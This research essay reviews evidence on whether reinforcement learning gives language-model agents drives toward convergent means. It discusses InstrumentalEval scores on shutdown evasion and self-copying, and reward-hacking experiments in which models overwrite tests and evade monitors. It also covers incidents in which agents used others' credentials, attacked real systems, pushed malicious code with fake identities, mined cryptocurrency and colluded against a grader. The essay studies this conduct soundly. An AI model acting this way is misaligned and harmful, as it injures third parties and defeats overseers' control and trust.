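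Reinforcement learning also does not prevent interference altogether. When Cai and colleagues trained Llama on chat and then on mathematics, its average chat score was −0.1, compared with 31.0 in the opposite order. Ding and colleagues' model scored 66.5 in mathematics after training on code and then mathematics, but this fell to 57.7 after further training on question answering and creative writing.

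The damage in Ding and colleagues' model was fairly easy to repair. Brief further training on mathematics brought the mathematics score back to 66.0. Undoing the question-answering update in a selected 9.8% of the network recovered 57% of the mathematics score lost during question-answering training. The model had therefore retained much of the knowledge it needed, even while it performed worse.

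### What interference can reveal about a planner

If one planner served every goal, improving it for one goal might be expected to improve it for the others too. On this reasoning, frequent conflict suggests that training has not produced general-purpose search. The forest example shows why the inference fails. The same two parameters serve both goals throughout, but the relation between the gradients depends on how strongly the goal signal reaches them:

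| Strength of the goal signal (k) | Gradient for the hut | Gradient for the hill | Cosine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | (1, 0.5) | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 |
| 1 | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 0 |
| 2 | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | 0.6 |

While the signal is weak, the agent can hardly tell the goals apart, and they compete over its general tendency to gather wood. Once the signal is strong, both goals mainly require the agent to respond to it. Goals that conflict early in training can therefore still share a mechanism at the end.

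*One Model for All Tasks* (2025) describes conflicts between tasks in an agent that plans with one shared world model and receives the task as an input. Learning to predict what happens next can also conflict with learning to predict reward or choose actions, even on a single task. On the robotics benchmark where resolving conflicts helped, the worst conflicts were in the critic, which estimates future reward, rather than in the part that chooses actions.

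A lack of conflict is just as ambiguous. If the agent had separate parameters for huts and hills, the gradients would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), and their cosine would be 0. The shared mechanism in the table also has a cosine of 0 when k is 1.

Transfer to goals the agent has not practised is more informative. The science score of Zhu and colleagues' model rose from 34.9 to 42.5 after reinforcement learning on mathematics alone, although the updates for different tasks were nearly orthogonal. But the model could have improved just by presenting its answers more clearly, which would not require a shared planner.

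In a stricter test, the forest agent would learn a new fact while pursuing only one goal. For example, the experimenter could introduce a tree that yields twice as much wood, let the agent discover this while building huts, and then tell it to build a boat. If the agent goes straight to the new tree, it is using the same knowledge for both goals. Giving it a goal that combines familiar steps in a new order would also test for a shared planner.

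Researchers could also look for circuits that several tasks share. Ding and colleagues compared the most active tenth of the neurons in each layer and found that roughly two-thirds of those for mathematics were also among the most active for question answering. The neurons that training changed most overlapped by less than a third for every pair of domains. Training on different tasks can therefore change different neurons even when the tasks activate many of the same ones, though the shared neurons might only be processing the prompt.

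To find out what the shared parts do, experimenters would have to disable them. If disabling the parts that plan a hut also stopped the agent from planning a boat, but left it able to walk and understand commands, that would be good evidence for a shared planner. Zhu and colleagues did a related test, in which they added together the parameter changes from separately trained models. Leaving out one task's changes lowered that task's score by an average of 7.1 points, while the other tasks improved by 0.6. The tasks seem to use separate skills, but leaving out a task's changes removes only what the extra training added. Any planner that the original model already had would still be there.

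Gradient measurements would be more useful if researchers also tracked how well the agent can tell its goals apart. If the account in the table is right, conflict between gradients should fade as that ability improves. If the conflict persists in an agent that already follows every command, a shortage of parameters or competition between separate skills is a more likely cause. The measurements should also cover individual modules, since Ding and colleagues found a cosine near zero for the whole network even though some modules consistently conflicted and others agreed.

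## Measured effects of reinforcement learning on language models

Gradient measurements show how training changes a network, but not whether the network pursues convergent means more often afterwards. Researchers can test this by comparing a language model before, during and after reinforcement learning. In the most detailed comparison, the model suggested such means less often after reinforcement learning than before. In other experiments, reinforcement learning made cheating much more common, but mainly when the training environments rewarded it.

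### Why the last training stage matters most

A language model starts by learning to predict text. Developers then usually train it in three more stages:

- In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate written answers.
- In preference optimisation, it sees pairs of answers, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one.
- In reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, it writes its own answers and a program grades them, for example by running code against a set of tests.

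If training makes models more inclined to use means that are useful for many goals, this is most likely to happen during reinforcement learning, the last stage. In fine-tuning, the model learns to copy its examples, whether or not what they contain is useful. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever tends to come before a good grade, but it strengthens the use of a means only if that means affects the grade. Money and extra copies of itself don't help a model solve an equation, but an agent with tools might finish more tasks if it looked for passwords or extra computing time.

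### A test made of written scenarios

Yufei He and colleagues created InstrumentalEval in 2025 to measure how often language models turn to convergent means. It consists of 76 written tasks covering six behaviours. The model replies in text, and a second language model, the judge, decides whether the reply shows the behaviour in question. UK Government BEIS's *InstrumentalEval*, an independent implementation, gives these results for GPT-4o:

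| Behaviour | Tasks | Original code | Independent version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evading shutdown | 20 | 100% | 95% |
| Running copies of itself | 13 | 77% | 85% |
| Hiding unwanted behaviour | 11 | 45% | 55% |
| Strategically appearing aligned | 11 | 64% | 36% |
| Deceptive behaviour | 11 | 9% | 0% |
| Hacking computer systems | 10 | 0% | 10% |

The biggest difference between the two versions, 64% against 36%, comes from just three tasks.

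He and colleagues used the test to compare reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1, with models trained mainly on human feedback. The reasoning models consistently scored higher, according to *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer and Instrumental Goals* (2025), a reading group review from MAI Alignment. But the group considers only the comparison between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 like for like, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. The other models may have differed in many ways besides their reinforcement learning.

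The group also objects that some prompts nudge the model towards the behaviour. In one task, the model is organising a climate conference that some sceptics plan to attend. The prompt asks for the model's plan, including any steps that people might not immediately notice, so a model that proposes something covert may just be answering the question.

The wording of the prompt can greatly change how often a model shows instrumental behavior. In *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, Hoscilowicz (2026) added a short ending to every task that either encouraged the model to preserve its ability to act or required transparency and obedience to overrides. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 Instruct model's rate of instrumental behavior was 81.7% with the first ending and 2.8% with the second. Before post-training, the rates were 60.0% and 25.4%. Post-training apparently made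 the model more responsive to the ending, so a change in score between training stages could also come from a change in how closely the model follows its prompt.

A more basic problem for the question of standing drives is that the tasks give the model a goal and check for unrequested means that might serve it. This is closer to measuring q₁, the rate of gathering wood in the forest example when the goal needs it, than q₀, the rate when it doesn't. A model with only shared competence could score high if it was willing to use means that people would object to.

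### The OLMo-3 checkpoints

Following one model through training is a better way to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, did this with OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released checkpoints from many points in training. The researchers gave 16 of these checkpoints the same 76 tasks. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as showing the behaviour.

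| Checkpoint | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After preference optimisation | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% |
| Step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Step 600 | 31.6% | 22.4–43.4% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
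| Step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final release | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise followed by a decline. The evidence that reinforcement learning caused any of the rise is weak. Most of the rise happened during preference optimisation. The nine checkpoints from step 50 to step 450 average 38.0%, almost exactly the same as the rate at the start of reinforcement learning. The peak at step 200 is a single checkpoint, six tasks above that starting point.

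The later decline is clearer, since the rate falls at every measured checkpoint after step 275. Between fine-tuning and the final release, 13 tasks stopped producing the behaviour and 3 started. The abstract gives p-values of 0.015 for a paired t-test and 0.03 for a Wilcoxon test, which does not assume normally distributed scores. The body of the paper gives 0.009 and 0.02 for the same tests. All four values are below the usual 0.05 threshold, but they come from tests for a decrease only. Testing for a change in either direction would roughly double them.

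The 32-billion-parameter version's rate fell from 35.5% after fine-tuning (interval 25.0–46.1%) to 22.4% at the end of training (13.2–32.9%). The researchers did not test the checkpoints in between, so it is unknown whether this model's rate also rose first.

The main weakness is the judging. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, scored all the replies as a second judge and agreed with GPT-4o on 69% of them on average. Agreement was 75.0% after fine-tuning, 55.3% at step 200 and 88.2% at the end. If Gemini had flagged nothing, agreement would have been 75.0%, 53.9% and 88.2%. Gemini therefore seems to have flagged almost nothing at any checkpoint, so neither its scores nor the rise in agreement after step 200 independently confirms the decline. Human ratings of a sample of replies would help.

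Alparslan and colleagues checked whether harmful-sounding prompts explained the decline. Such wording, together with two other features of the prompts, accounted for only 15% of the variation in scores, and removing the wording's linear effect left the decline unchanged. They also limited replies to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words, so a model that learns to reason at greater length may run out of space before it proposes a plan.

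Even if the decline is real, it could have several causes. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems may have narrowed the model's replies to reasoning that earned good grades, making talk of evading shutdown less likely. The model may just as well have stopped mentioning such plans while remaining just as inclined to carry them out. Alparslan and colleagues warn against treating their result as evidence that models trained this way are broadly safe.

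The result is also weak evidence about agents that act in many environments. A mathematics problem gives a model almost no opportunity to benefit from money, access or staying switched on, so a decline after such training does not contradict the argument that training reinforces useful means. Written answers are also weak evidence of how a model would act. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested agents that could use tools and found that they rarely broke rules to reach their goals. They did so more often when the forbidden shortcut was more useful or was necessary for success, while raising the stakes of the task had less effect. This is roughly what one would expect from agents that use a means because it helps them complete the task.

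### What the environments reward

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, compared two kinds of reinforcement learning on the same starting models. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow a written constitution that, among other rules, prohibited gaming evaluations. They taught one version of the model that the rules applied because the constitution assigned them, and taught another to justify the rules by American interests.

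Each model then went through 50 steps of coding training. In the standard training, it fixed bugs, and the researchers restored the tests before grading so that it couldn't pass by editing them. In the other training, every environment had some loophole that let the model earn reward by cheating. Afterwards they measured cheating on 204 programming tasks with tests that contradicted the instructions, so that no honest solution could pass. They also measured how often the models lied under pressure:

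| Measure | Constitution | After standard training | After training that rewarded cheating |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheating | Assigned rules | 0.5% | 52% |
| Cheating | American interests | 6.4% | 13% |
| Lying | Assigned rules | 25.2% | 29.4% |
| Lying | American interests | 22.7% | 20.0% |

Training that rewarded cheating made cheating much more common, at least in the model with assigned rules. The gap between the two models after this training may not mean much, because results varied widely between repeated runs. The standard training increased lying in both models, from about 18%, but was run only once per model.

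Khursheed and colleagues also mixed questions about the constitution into the training that rewarded cheating. The questions made up about a quarter of the training text, and the model earned rewards for following the constitution's rules, but this did not reduce cheating on the programming tasks. On written tasks without tools, models trained on the constitution questions cheated less than models trained on ordinary chat instead (about 25% against 37%). Each kind of training thus mainly affected behaviour in situations fairly similar to the training, as with the agent that cuts wood in forests but ignores logs in a warehouse.

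Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt (2026), in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, reached a similar conclusion with larger models. They trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on varied coding environments with loopholes. The models learned many tricks, such as overwriting tests or replacing the program that ran them, and used some of them in unfamiliar environments. But when the obvious trick failed, they often gave up without looking for another. In a maze task, they could have searched the file system for the reward function and exploited it, but they rarely looked. Yudelson and colleagues infer that the models had learned a collection of tricks rather than a general drive for reward.

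In one test, a model could speed up a calculation by acquiring more processors than it was supposed to have, a means that would serve many different goals. Cheating on this test rose steadily during training, but the models mainly cheated by computing the answers before the timer started. Taking extra processors would not have shown a standing drive to acquire them, because they would have helped with the task itself.

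Training on exploitable environments can have much worse effects. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026) describes a large model that Anthropic trained on 80 environments from its production training that the company knew were exploitable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitors. The researchers found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself or sought reward beyond the current episode. These results fit an agent that will use almost any means to complete its current task, but the tests may have missed weaker drives.

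### The number and variety of environments

None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on many goals. Khursheed and colleagues' two kinds of training differed in what they rewarded and also in variety, because the standard one used only bug fixing while the other used four types of programming task. No published experiment seems to vary the number or variety of environments and measure how often a language model pursues convergent means.

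Researchers do vary the environments for other reasons. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes many recent efforts to make agents more capable by adding tasks and environments. *EnvScaler* (2026) increased the number of environments used for supervised fine-tuning, but measured only how well the model performed its tasks.

*Some natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking* (2026) reproduced an earlier Anthropic experiment with open models. According to Yudelson and colleagues, it used programming contest problems with three loopholes and produced some misbehaviour beyond cheating, though inconsistently. Their own environments were more varied and produced almost no such misbehaviour. This comparison doesn't show whether variety made the difference, because the studies also differed in the models they used and in whether anyone had told the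 models about the loopholes.

Yudelson and colleagues suggest that more varied training environments could make a general drive either less or more likely. A model trained on only a few loopholes might learn to represent itself as a cheater in general, while more varied loopholes might teach it separate tricks. Alternatively, their environments may have been too similar to produce a general drive, and more variety would have produced one. Experimenters could test which effect occurs by training copies of one model for the same number of steps in 5, 50 or 500 environments, making sure that logging in is useful for 80% of the tasks in each set. They could then measure how often each copy logs in when doing so is of no use.

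### Pleasing the grader

All the environments, however varied, have a grader, and satisfying it always earns reward. Satisfying the grader is rewarded more consistently than obedience, because graders sometimes reward things that nobody asked for. This matters for the earlier reply to Ngo and colleagues, which was that training should favour obedience over gathering wood because obedience is rewarded more consistently.

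In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether reinforcement learning produces this proxy goal. They took checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task.

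| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A shorter account of the same work, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), reports a similar change on a test about falsifying records. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader also generally increased during training, while its response to other authorities changed much less. These results come from one training run, but they are the clearest evidence here that reinforcement learning can strengthen a tendency that applies across tasks.

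A tendency to please graders is different from a drive for resources or survival, but it makes such drives harder to test for. A model that looks for signs of what a grader wants might leave login details alone during a test because it suspects the test rewards restraint. It might then collect them in ordinary use, where it expects to be judged only on whether it finishes the task.

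## Workarounds and unprompted resource use by language-model agents

In 2025 and 2026, developers and a government institute reported several incidents in which language-model agents obtained access, money or computing power without being asked to. These agents could run programs and often had internet access, whereas the OLMo-3 model, which came to suggest such means less often, only wrote text. Usually the agent was trying to get past an obstacle to its task. The main exceptions are an agent that mined cryptocurrency during training and a group of agents that risked their own tasks to help one another.

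### Four explanations for an unrequested action

Suppose an agent has to summarise a dataset, but the website requires an access token. The agent finds a colleague's token on the same computer and uses it. At least four explanations fit, and they differ in what they predict if the agent already has a valid token of its own:

| Explanation | What the agent does if it has its own token |
| --- | --- |
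| It chose the token as a means to this task | Ignores the colleague's token |
| It has a general habit of persisting past obstacles | Ignores the colleague's token, but works around the next obstacle even if it ought to stop and ask |
| It has a standing drive for resources | Takes the colleague's token anyway |
| It is repeating cheating that training rewarded, or playing a character | Takes the token if the situation resembles that cheating or if taking it suits the character |

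In most reported incidents, the agent's task was blocked, and all four explanations predict a workaround in that case. Distinguishing skill from drive requires testing agents when they have no use for the means.

### Working around a blocked task

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the mildest cases, which involve Claude, the company's family of language models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Its tasks included ordinary ones such as searching the web and collecting data. Anthropic attributes most cases to persistence, meaning that when Claude could not finish the task as given, it worked around a restriction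 instead of stopping. The company considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations.

Getting the data and the web pages clearly served the tasks. Submitting the form is harder to judge, but it gave Claude nothing it could keep or use for another goal. All of these actions can be explained without assuming a standing drive for resources. Anthropic also thinks clearer instructions about permitted actions might have prevented some of the failures.

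Ordinary training could easily produce a habit of persisting. Under GRPO, a task that the agent always fails has no effect on the network, so the agent learns mainly from tasks where trying another route sometimes worked. It learns when to stop only if some training tasks reward stopping.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four more serious incidents. In each, the agent had to find a hidden piece of data in a hacking exercise. According to the prompts, the agent had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, and the agents broke into real systems. After identifying these incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as severe.

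One of these agents, Claude Mythos 5, decided to publish a malicious software package. It needed an email address to do this, and a phone number to get the email address. To buy a number, it tried to use other people's payment credentials and searched for cryptocurrency. When this failed, it found a free email service and carried on.

Money is a standard example of a convergent means, but here the agent sought it for one purchase and continued without it once it had a free alternative. Agent A treats wood the same way. The evidence would be stronger if the agent that sought money had found it and taken only what it needed.

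Anthropic found no sign in any of the incidents that a model had goals beyond its assigned task. In some cases the models tried to stop the task, which an agent with a strong drive to keep running would be unlikely to do. Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness, meaning a willingness to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm, combined with biased reasoning about whether the systems were real.

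Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers re-ran parts of the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Mythos 5 kept attacking when the researchers made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

### The AI Security Institute's incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had its own incident in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs in which seven models attempted hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve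 it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

AISI concludes that the agent did all this to complete its task. Some prompts contained errors that led the agent to believe there was no permitted solution, so a workaround would have looked like the only way to succeed. But in other runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went outside the exercise. This suggests that it didn't use workarounds only as a last resort, perhaps because it had a habit of trying every available route. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox (the sealed-off environment it ran in) or attack AISI's own systems, though an agent that wanted computing power or access for its own sake might have tried both.

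One of the actions is harder to connect to the agent's own task. An agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing accounts it had created. Later agents found and used the accounts. The first agent may have done this to get help in return. It may also have been acting like the forest agent that stocks up on wood for its next goal, except that other agents would benefit from the stock.

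AISI's researchers later replayed the incident in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications for this. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI (2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real person with no part in the exercise did not lower the rate of attacks. When asked separately, the model often acknowledged that attacking would do harm. The researchers found similar but less pronounced problems in other developers' models.

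This bears on Thorstad's argument that an agent might consider a means useful but not worth the harm. Mythos 5 could recognise the harm, but recognising it did little to restrain the model. However, an agent could behave this way without any drive for power, just by giving its present task far more weight than anything else.

### Mining cryptocurrency

The best candidate for resource gathering that served no task is cryptocurrency mining by ROME, an agent that Alibaba trained for programming and other computer work in a large collection of sandboxed environments. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that a firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the company's training servers, including traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The ROME team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring and coincided with episodes in which the agent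 was using tools and running code. The agent had used the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency and, in another case, had opened an unauthorised remote connection to an outside machine.

The team calls these actions "instrumental side effects" of autonomous tool use under reinforcement learning. The word "instrumental" suggests the actions were a means to something, but the task prompts contained no instructions to take them, and the team notes that the tasks did not require them. A programming agent does not normally need money to pass its tests, and mining takes computing power away from other work. The remote connection is more ambiguous, because an agent might open one to get a file or a tool.

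ROME apparently did the equivalent of cutting wood on the way to the hill in the forest example, but a standing drive isn't the only possible reason. ROME had learned from about a million code repositories and from records of people administering computers, which could well have included mining programs, so it might have reproduced one without treating money as valuable. It might also have run someone else's program without knowing that the program mined currency, although the team says the agent's logs show it initiating the steps that led to the traffic.

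Reinforcement learning may have done little to discourage the mining. If the agent still passed its tests, mining did not reduce its reward, and the habit could persist like Agent B's. The violations were also intermittent, with no clear pattern over time, whereas a strong drive should appear whenever the agent has suitable hardware. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare the tasks in the mining episodes with those in the other episodes. They could also test whether ROME still mines when mining takes time it needs for its task.

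### Agents that helped one another

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems worked against their own tasks by attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Independent investigators found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had discovered a way to communicate, and that 700 of them worked together on the attack (Cotra, 2026, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*).

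The agents already had a method for getting the answer to any of the problems, but they believed an automated scorer would check whether they had found it in the intended way. Most of them attacked Hugging Face to learn more about the scorer. The attack served their expected score rather than the task its designers intended. This resembles the tendency to please graders that Højmark and colleagues measured in checkpoints of OpenAI's o3.

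Some agents also volunteered for experiments that might make them fail their own problem but would give the others useful information. Several of these ended their runs early. Cotra, one of the investigators, adds that agents were often eager to improve the whole group's abilities even when this did not particularly help with their task.

This behavior is better evidence than the workarounds that agents have a tendency that does not depend on the assigned task. But it fits oddly with a drive towards resources or survival, because the volunteers gave up their own chances. Agents often pressured each other to make these sacrifices, much as people do, so they may have been imitating human teamwork. Their training may also have rewarded cooperation in other settings.

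### Cheating, characters and misguided power-seeking

When training rewards a model for cheating, the model can also start to misbehave in other ways. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* covers a 2025 Anthropic paper about a model trained in coding environments used to develop Claude. The model began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do so.

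This explanation fits the Hugging Face attack well, since the agents were trying to deceive a scorer. It fits the mining less well, because mining doesn't deceive a grader or earn any reward. The evidence for Mythos 5 is mixed. Anthropic found examples of biased reasoning in its reinforcement learning runs, but these did not become more common as training went on, so the environments probably did not reward such reasoning directly.

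A model may also behave like a character it has read about. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that Claude resorted to blackmail in earlier tests. Anthropic now believes the behaviour originally came from internet text that depicts AI as evil and interested in self-preservation. Such text could give an agent a tendency to protect itself even if self-preservation had never helped it complete a task.

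*Misguided power-seeking* (Taylor, 2026) argues that reinforcement learning and the adoption of characters can both give models a non-instrumental tendency to seek power, meaning that they seek it without having worked out that it would help. Taylor adds that current models can be excellent at narrow tasks with checkable results, such as hacking, but poor at judging whether a step would help a larger plan. Such a model might competently carry out dangerous steps in a plan that had no realistic chance of success.

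Taylor thinks this danger could arrive before the more familiar one, in which a model seeks power because it can reasonably expect to succeed. He therefore recommends more work on limiting models' options. His argument rests on three imagined scenarios, which show that the danger is possible but not how often it would occur. Still, ROME's mining has some of the features Taylor describes, since the agent carried out a difficult step competently with no apparent use for the proceeds.

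Researchers could test which tendency a model has by observing what it does when an attempt to gain power is hopeless. A model that seeks power only as a means should stop, while a model with Taylor's kind of tendency might continue.

### Did instrumental convergence predict this?

Commentators disagree about whether these incidents support the instrumental convergence thesis. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) calls the investigators' findings "exactly what has been predicted" on several levels.

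Arepo (2026), in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, takes nearly the opposite view and criticises the use of the thesis to explain the Hugging Face attack. Arepo groups the thesis with other sweeping predictions that people made before there was any evidence, few of which have come true. Arepo argues that people have defined the thesis so vaguely that it may never have made a meaningful prediction about the real world. Arepo considers even the best interpretation of the thesis a poor model of how AI behaves, and wants a more grounded framework to replace it.

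The incidents provide some evidence for both sides. Agents sought access, information and money when these would help, as one would expect from Bostrom's list. But the list also includes self-preservation, and some agents tried to stop their tasks or put their own runs at risk for others.

The thesis also doesn't predict how often agents will take unsanctioned actions. In AISI's tests, they did so in 9 of 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The figures were 1 of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. Access and information were useful to all seven models, so most of the difference must come from their abilities and training, though errors in some of the prompts may have contributed.

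Calling the thesis itself "incoherent" seems too strong. The claim that some means help with many goals is clear enough, and Turner and Tadepalli proved a version of it. Arepo's criticism is more persuasive against citing the thesis after an incident as though it explained why that particular agent acted as it did.

### How fixed is the tendency?

If training on many environments inevitably produced a strong tendency to take whatever is useful, newer models should have it too. In two kinds of test, Anthropic's newer models showed much less of it than Mythos 5. The first row below comes from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), and the second from Anthropic's recreation of the incident in which Mythos 5 went looking for money:

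| Behaviour | Mythos 5 | Newer models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox | 39% | 3.3% (Opus 5.5), 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) |
| Took severely harmful action in the recreated exercise | About 80% | About 30% (Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1) |

The sandbox rate fell about twelvefold while the models remained highly capable agents, so the tendency seems to depend more on the details of training than on capability or having many goals. Anthropic suspects that changes to its training environments explain some of the improvement. In support, it found that adding more alignment environments to reinforcement learning reduced biased reasoning on a held-out test.

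However, these are different models, so the fall does not show that further training would remove the tendency from a model that already has it. Even at the remaining rate of 3.1%, an agent would have a 96% chance of taking outside credentials at least once in a hundred tempting situations, if each were independent.

The newer models may also behave better partly because they recognise tests. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models attacked less often but more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) notes that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being evaluated. In Anthropic's recreation, the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so awareness does not always make a model more careful.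 If awareness explains most of the improvement, the rate of workarounds should have fallen much less in ordinary use than in tests.

Even a real fall in the rate would not show whether these models have a standing drive. An agent can take credentials from outside its sandbox because they help with its task. Better training might also make it respect the boundary without changing what it does with resources inside. A model with a 3.1% rate could still collect every password it was allowed to see, including ones it had no use for.
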